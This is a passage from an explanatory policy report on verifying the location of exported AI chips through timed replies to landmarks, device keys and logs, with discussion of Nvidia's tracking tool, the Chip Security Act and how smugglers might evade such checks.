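A single nearby landmark can narrow the location more. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply in 2 ms, the chip is within 300 km of it. That area includes much of the Malay Peninsula and a strip of Sumatra, but central Singapore is just outside it. The Singapore landmark's 1,200 km circle contains the whole area, so it doesn't narrow the location any further.

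Some methods instead use typical internet speeds to estimate a chip's distance from each landmark. These estimates are more precise but easier to manipulate. An owner could shift the estimated position by delaying replies to some landmarks and not others. With the circles, the same delays would only enlarge the area of overlap. IAPS also warns that dark fibre, private cable without the usual congestion and detours, could carry replies faster than the typical speeds these methods use. The circles would still be valid because the replies couldn't travel faster than light.

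Even with good coverage, the results are coarse. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light travels that distance and back in about 0.2 ms. If the Malaysian buyer secretly sold ten servers to a firm across town, every chip could keep passing the test while the log missed 80 transfers.

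### The bound applies to whoever holds the key

The landmark measures the distance to whatever computes the reply. If only the chip has the key, the chip must have computed it. But a computer in Kuala Lumpur that held keys extracted from the 80 smuggled chips would also pass the timing test, because its replies would arrive in 8 ms. Relaying challenges to a distant chip can't make that chip seem closer than it is, but an attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements.

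Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by the hardware's physical characteristics instead of stored keys, which someone with physical access might extract. Their proof of concept identified previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A regulator would need to know whether the fingerprints stay stable over years of heavy use and whether a determined owner could imitate one. The fingerprint would also have to be part of the timed reply, or a nearby computer could answer the ping while the real chip supplied the fingerprint from abroad.

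*Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proves that, even with many landmarks, a device cannot prove its position if it has no key that an attacker lacks. Suppose two landmarks are 600 km apart and a device claims to be halfway between them. Each landmark sends half of a challenge at the same moment, and the device needs both halves to compute the answer. At light speed, the halves reach the midpoint after 1 ms, and the answer reaches both landmarks after 2 ms.

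Two accomplices, each 100 km from the midpoint on opposite sides, can fake this:

1. Each accomplice intercepts the half from the nearer landmark after 0.67 ms.
2. Each keeps a copy and sends another to the other accomplice, 200 km away. The copies arrive at 1.33 ms.
3. Each computes the answer from both halves and sends it to the nearer landmark, also 200 km away. Both answers arrive at 2 ms.

The landmarks receive the right answer exactly on time, although nobody is at the midpoint. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because the accomplices can compute anything an honest device without a secret could. Chandran and colleagues showed that enough accomplices can defeat any classical scheme of this kind. A scheme can avoid this result if the landmarks send more data than the accomplices can store. Accomplices can't copy quantum messages as they can classical ones, but Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues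 later showed that accomplices who share enough entanglement can defeat quantum schemes too.

If answering the challenge requires a device key, the accomplices can copy and forward the challenge but can't answer it. They have to send it to the real chip and wait for the reply, which takes at least as long as the direct round trip, so one honest landmark is enough to establish the distance bound. If the smugglers have copied the key, they can put a copy near each landmark and no longer need the trick with two halves.

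### Satellites and networks

GPS would give a far more precise position, but the chip's owner can fake it more easily. The figures in the table come from IAPS.

| Method | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals, and data centres may block the real ones |
| Phone masts, Wi-Fi and network addresses | 50 to 500 metres in most cities | The infrastructure is insecure, and the chip usually needs an added antenna |
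| Timed replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Results are coarse, and landmarks are costly to place and protect |

IAPS thinks the first two methods are probably secure enough for an owner who is very worried about being caught, such as a closely supervised international company. A smuggler who expects a large profit has more reason to try faking them.

### What CSET's model found

In *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared five kinds of method for locating exported chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and timed replies. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on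 verifiability or accuracy. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This is plausible, since a landmark can test thousands of chips repeatedly at little extra cost, while each visit needs staff and travel. But the ranking depends on the scenarios the researchers chose, and nobody knows how many smugglers would manage to copy a chip's key. Feldgoise said timed replies have serious limitations and that their deterrent effect is "unknowable". The researchers would reserve inspections for following up suspicious results.

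Avellar and Grunewald reach a similar view without a simulation. They rate timed replies as highly effective and not invasive, and would use them as a first check before a video or on-site inspection. They also class the method as novel, meaning regulators don't yet use it to verify exports.

Cost is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even the upper estimate cited earlier, $12.5 million a year, would be $1.25 per chip each year if spread over ten million chips, compared with a price of about $50,000 per chip in the Malaysian example.

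### Nvidia's fleet software

Many data centres that buy Nvidia's chips already use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

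On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the optional tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The Malaysian buyer would be covered if it rented its servers to local firms, but an estate agency like Janford Realtor would not. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

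Nvidia says more than 100,000 chips are already covered, while the estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is over 450,000. The smuggled chips are probably the least likely to be running the software.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence assesses location from communication delays and from server telemetry, which the machines report about themselves. An owner might falsify the telemetry but can't shorten the delay before a signed reply arrives. An auditor would therefore want to see the timing measurements and which landmarks took them, as well as the software's conclusion.

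Some sellers have a reason to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Richard Rudometkin, who manages sales at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026) that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried that the new licence rules would slow business with honest customers. Many lawful buyers might accept location checks in exchange for faster licensing, though a smuggler with a copied key could claim the same benefit.

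### The dispute over feasibility and privacy

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, came out against the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him during technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, and Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing.

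Foster supports the bill, so his account alone wouldn't settle the question. Nvidia's announcement later that month makes his account more credible, since a company would be unlikely to require customers to use a tool it couldn't supply. But neither the announcement nor the 100,000 chips show that the system would withstand an owner who was trying to cheat. The bill's toughest option, a ping when a chip comes online, would need to withstand such an owner.

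Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, partly because chips end up in servers in complicated and often opaque installations. That objection seems weaker now that Nvidia monitors so many chips. The article's other objection is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Timed replies can't distinguish between the two because the chip's location is the same, so the regulator would need other information about the customer.

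Supporters also expect a commercial benefit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more exports, which allow more diversion. With the checks, BIS could approve more sales and investigate the suspicious ones.

The Action Fund also says that timed replies protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. IAPS says they would let owners prove roughly where their chips are without invasive monitoring. That is a fair description of one result, which might only place a chip within 1,200 km of Singapore. Thousands of results could reveal more, such as how many chips a company runs and when it switches them on. A landmark could limit this by testing chips at random times and giving the regulator only the results it needs. Fleet software can collect much more than reply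 times. Martin reports that Nvidia's tool is open source, which should make it easier for customers to check what it sends.

### The Chip Security Act

By July 2026, lawmakers had moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual US defence bill. China objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The measures were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year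 for more than half a century.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes at length. The final text may differ. The March version sets these terms:

- **Basic checks.** Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether they have gone to a destination of concern, as far as is practicable. Timed replies would qualify, and so would periodic inspections.
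- **Reports of failed checks.** Within the same year, Commerce must issue a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. The rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.
- **Stronger mechanisms.** Commerce must assess these within two years of enactment. It then has up to two more years to require any that it considers appropriate, but it doesn't have to require any.

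If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by December 2027, while any stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030. Rehman points out that the May 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic checks. She also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice.

The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the bill partly because it would let companies choose how to verify locations, but Rehman reads the March version as leaving that choice to Commerce. Who chooses matters because inspections every few years would be easy to provide but could miss a sale for months, while a landmark could test a working chip every day.

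The reporting rule matches what timed replies can establish. It covers a failure to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, so BIS would not need proof that the chip was in China. But a poor internet route could cause the same failure, so BIS would receive many reports about lawful data centres unless their owners could fix the route or arrange another check.

Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants chips "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. Timed replies often can't identify the country. The 8 ms reply from Kuala Lumpur rules out China but leaves several countries possible. A regulator who knew the log placed the chip in Malaysia could at least check whether the reply was consistent with that entry.

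The March version would allow but not require Commerce to keep such a record, listing the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it could help with current enforcement and verifying a later treaty. Without it, BIS might learn that a chip was outside China but not which company was supposed to have it.

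## Reading the records together when a chip stops answering

A landmark can rule out that a chip is in China only if the chip replies, and a smuggler can leave the landmark's challenges unanswered. To interpret a missing reply, a regulator has to know that the chip exists, who is responsible for it and when it last answered. The regulator can get these facts from the factory's key list, the signed transfer entries and the timed attestations. All three can go into one Merkle log with outside witnesses.

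### One server from factory to rack

Take one server in the Malaysian order, and count the days from the enrolment of its eight chips at the packaging and test firm.

| Day | Record | What it establishes | Who vouches for it | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight certificates on the factory's key list | Eight genuine chips exist, each with its own key | The plant and Nvidia | For the chips' life, unless somebody extracts a key |
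| 20 | Signed replies on the server builder's test bench | All eight chips work, and the builder put them in this server | The chips' signatures, and the builder for the server number | Until the builder switches the server off |
| 30 | Sale to the distributor | Both firms accept that the distributor has the server | The two firms | Until the next handover, reported or not |
| 50 | Handover to the Malaysian buyer | Both firms accept that the buyer has the server | The two firms | Until the next handover, reported or not |
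| 71 | Signed replies to the Singapore landmark within 8 ms | All eight chips are within 1,200 km of Singapore, so they are not in China | The chips' signatures and the landmark's clock | Only for the moment of the reply |

The server has no power between day 20 and day 71, so the regulator has only the firms' signatures for those 51 days. Even the replies on day 71 show only that eight chips from the key list are running somewhere around Singapore, which is consistent with what the buyer signed on day 50.

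### When the server leaves

Suppose the buyer unplugs the server on day 100 and has it flown to Shenzhen without reporting the sale. None of the existing records changes. The first sign of trouble is a missing reply, so how soon the regulator notices depends on how often it checks.

It also depends on how many missed replies the regulator tolerates. IAPS recommends comparing measurements over hours or days, and flagging a chip only when the suspicious readings form a consistent pattern. The same caution makes sense for missed replies, since an honest data centre can lose its connection for an evening. If the server leaves at a random moment between two checks, the delays are:

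| Checks | The regulator acts after | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | One missed reply | 15 days | 30 days |
| Monthly | Two missed replies | 45 days | 60 days |
| Daily | One missed reply | 12 hours | 1 day |
| Daily | Three missed replies | 2.5 days | 3 days |

Even daily checks are too slow to stop chips from leaving on a four-hour flight, but they let investigators question the buyer within the week, when the carrier still has its records and the warehouse may still have its camera footage. If chips are checked monthly and allowed one missed reply, a front company could have two months to sell everything and close.

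More frequent checks don't help if the server never reaches the rack. Suppose the distributor and the buyer conspire to send it to China on day 35, and both sign for a delivery in Malaysia on day 50. No reply is due yet, because the regulator expects a new server to spend some time in a box. If the rules allow 90 days from the sale to the distributor, the first reply is due on day 120, 85 days after the diversion. A shorter deadline would expose the diversion sooner, but it would also flag honest buyers whose buildings aren't ready.

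After a sale across town, the chips might never miss a reply, and the regulator would need an inspection to discover the move.

### Why silence is likelier than a false location

The new holder in Shenzhen could also connect the server and let it answer. The replies would then take at least 17 ms to reach Singapore. This would give the regulator a slow measurement and a network address to investigate. To make the chips appear to be in Malaysia, the smugglers would have to extract the device keys or take over a landmark, and either would take skill and money.

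According to IAPS, ordinary firewalls typically block incoming challenges, so owners have to configure their networks to let them through. If a smuggler does nothing, the chips will therefore stay silent and still train models just as well. Silence would hurt the smuggler only if the chips needed a licence that expired without a fresh reply.

IAPS lists as suspicious both chips that have never reported a location and chips that used to report and then stopped. A regulator should probably count the two groups separately, because their innocent explanations differ. A chip that has never reported may still be in its box, but one that stopped reporting has been in a working server, so a shipping delay is a less likely explanation.

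### Innocent reasons for silence

Servers have no power while on a ship or in a warehouse. Data centres keep spare chips on a shelf and send faulty ones away for repair. Some operators isolate their networks from the internet for security, and all operators eventually retire old equipment.

Repairs probably account for very little of the total. If 0.45% of chips are replaced each year, the rate mentioned earlier, and each faulty chip is offline for a month, fewer than 400 in a million would be silent for this reason at any one time.

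Shipping and storage matter much more while the number of chips is growing quickly. Suppose half the chips in a registry are less than a year old, deliveries are spread evenly over the year, and each chip spends 51 days between the test bench and the rack, as in the example. About 7% of all registered chips would then be in shipping or storage. Stockpiles can add to this share. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those chips could not answer a challenge while in storage, whatever their legal status.

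Isolated data centres are the hardest to estimate, because nobody appears to have published a count of exported accelerators that run without an internet connection. That count can't be worked out from the number of chips in Nvidia's fleet software, since a chip outside the software may well be online. A regulator would have to use the scheme's first months to learn how often chips normally fail to answer, and some of the chips in that sample would already be in China.

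### How many silent chips are diverted

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a registry lists N = 1,000,000 chips, of which D = 30,000 are diverted and silent. If a share s of the other chips is silent for innocent reasons, the share of silent chips that smugglers have diverted is

D / (D + s(N − D))

If s is 5%, 48,500 of the 970,000 lawful chips are silent. The regulator sees 78,500 silent chips in total, and 30,000 of them, or 38%, are diverted.

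| Lawful chips that are silent | Number of lawful silent chips | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,700 | 76% |
| 2% | 19,400 | 61% |
| 5% | 48,500 | 38% |
| 10% | 97,000 | 24% |
| 20% | 194,000 | 13% |

Silence is a useful lead in every row because a silent chip is more likely to have been diverted than a chip drawn at random from the whole registry, which has only a 3% chance. In most rows, though, it is poor proof of diversion. If a regulator fined every owner of a silent chip, more than 60% of the fines in the 5% row would punish lawful conduct.

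The 3% is a guess, but public estimates imply a similar share. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an Epoch AI figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.3%, with a range of 1.4% to 7.9%. This is only a rough check, because the two figures may not count chips in the same way. If 5% of lawful chips are silent, the diverted share of silent chips would be about 22% at the bottom of that range and 63% at the top.

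In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) describe a working group's discussion of how officials might use such signals. Its members valued rough location data for deciding which chips to investigate first, including those that "go dark", but did not regard it as proof against diversion. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET similarly told Tavenner that location checks generate leads, and that enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings because preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

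### Making owners account for silence

The regulator can't do much about the number of diverted chips in the short run, but it can reduce the number of lawful chips that stop responding without explanation. IAPS would have owners report events such as resale and decommissioning when a chip is legitimately offline. The rules could go further and require owners to declare any downtime in advance, with the reason, the chip's address and the date it will respond again.

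If owners declare 90% of the lawful silent chips, only 4,850 of the 48,500 remain unexplained. If smugglers declare nothing, 86% of all unexplained chips would be diverted ones. But smugglers can also file false declarations, and if they declare 80% of their chips as stored or broken, only 6,000 diverted chips remain unexplained, while the other 24,000 are hidden among 43,650 honest declarations.

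The regulator therefore has to check the declarations. Owners could return broken chips and let an inspector see those in storage. In the last row of the table, every diverted chip fails this check, and so do 2% of the honestly declared ones, perhaps because their owners have misplaced them.

| Rule | Diverted chips under suspicion | Lawful chips under suspicion | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
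| No declarations | 30,000 | 48,500 | 38% |
| Declarations, and smugglers file none | 30,000 | 4,850 | 86% |
| Declarations, and smugglers file for 80% of their chips | 6,000 | 4,850 | 55% |
| The same declarations, with returns and inspections | 30,000 | 5,723 | 84% |

Testing all 67,650 declared chips would be expensive, but a small sample is often enough to expose a false declaration. If the Malaysian buyer claims that ten servers are in a warehouse when all ten are abroad, the inspector can pick any one of them and ask the buyer to switch it on. A dummy would fail this test because it can't sign a challenge. If the buyer sold only five servers and kept the other five in the warehouse, a single random pick would have an even chance of missing the sale.

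Returned chips need more care, because a truly dead chip can't sign anything either. A smuggler might buy scrap accelerators and send them in under the missing chips' numbers. Receiving staff would have to identify each chip from marks on the silicon or package.

For an isolated data centre, an inspector could challenge the chips on site and add the signed replies to the log afterwards. With a visit every 90 days, a server removed at a random time would be gone for 45 days on average before anyone noticed. The operator would also have to accept regular visitors in a building it had isolated for security, and some governments would refuse. In those cases, an agreement could treat the chips as unverified rather than assume they were still there.

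The United States already requires declarations from some buyers. When BIS introduced a programme for pre-approved foreign data centres, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators would have to send BIS a record of their current inventory twice a year, with the dates they received the items. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the inventory requirement to other buyers. However, a server removed the day after a report could be missing for nearly six months before the next one is due, and a dishonest operator could keep listing it after that.

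### A chip that never moves

The Malaysian buyer could also keep all 1,000 servers, answer every challenge on time and rent the servers over the internet to a company in Beijing. The log would still be complete and accurate, and the timed replies would be correct. IAPS places this case outside the scope of its location scheme and leaves it to other kinds of enforcement.

Until recently the rental was also lawful. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside its export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a licence. Tang and Tran describe cloud access as a path of least resistance around the chip controls.

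The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that gap without directly regulating cloud services. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

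"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing speed in US export rules. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, so at least 571 H200s fit under the limit. If the Malaysian servers contained H200s, the buyer could rent 71 of its 1,000 servers to the Beijing company without exceeding the limit.

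A customer who wanted more could rent from several providers. The rule adds together data centres that share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole, but ten unrelated companies might each stay under the limit. Some members of the working group that Tang and Tran describe thought that if a customer could split a workload across about ten clusters, regulators might have to set thresholds ten times lower. That would lower the limit here to about 57 H200s, and cloud companies would have to examine many more lawful customers, including start-ups and university laboratories.

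Morrison Foerster notes that the control also covers a later change of use, when a data centre that had been serving permitted customers starts giving restricted customers access above the threshold. The data centre may then need a new licence, even though no chip has moved and the owner is the same. A log could record this change, but the entry would depend on the operator reporting its own customers truthfully.

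Device keys and reply times can't test such an entry. Billing records are more promising, because cloud companies already meter what each customer uses. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the capacity that providers allocate to customers, which they rate as moderately effective and relatively invasive. An auditor could check the chips in the registry against the provider's customer accounts and its own workloads, and ask who was using any that appeared in neither. The Beijing company could still rent through an intermediary in a third country, and Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese customers have hidden their identities this way. The provider's accounts would then name the intermediary instead of the company using the chips.

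### Chips older than the log

A missing reply is informative only if the regulator expected one. Chips that vendors sold before the scheme began have no log entries, so the regulator won't notice when they don't reply, wherever they are.

Of the 20.2 million frontier chips in the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, or roughly three million chips, though it looked only for large sites.

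Koopmanschap and Barten would have owners declare most existing chips when a country joins an agreement, and then search for any left out. If every new chip is logged at the factory, that search has to succeed only once. Smaller sites are harder to find. They report that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the same rate of about one kilowatt per chip, the Malaysian data centre would use 8 megawatts, slightly below that threshold. Ten smuggled servers would use about 80 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

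The H100 already has a device key, so if Nvidia's plants kept every certificate they issued for it, a regulator could use that list to work out which chips to ask about. Owners could declare the chips they hold and have each one answer a challenge. The remaining keys would belong to chips that were scrapped, forgotten or hidden. The regulator still wouldn't know where those chips were, but it would know how many there were, and if one later turned up for repair or resale, it could ask the holder to explain the chip's history.
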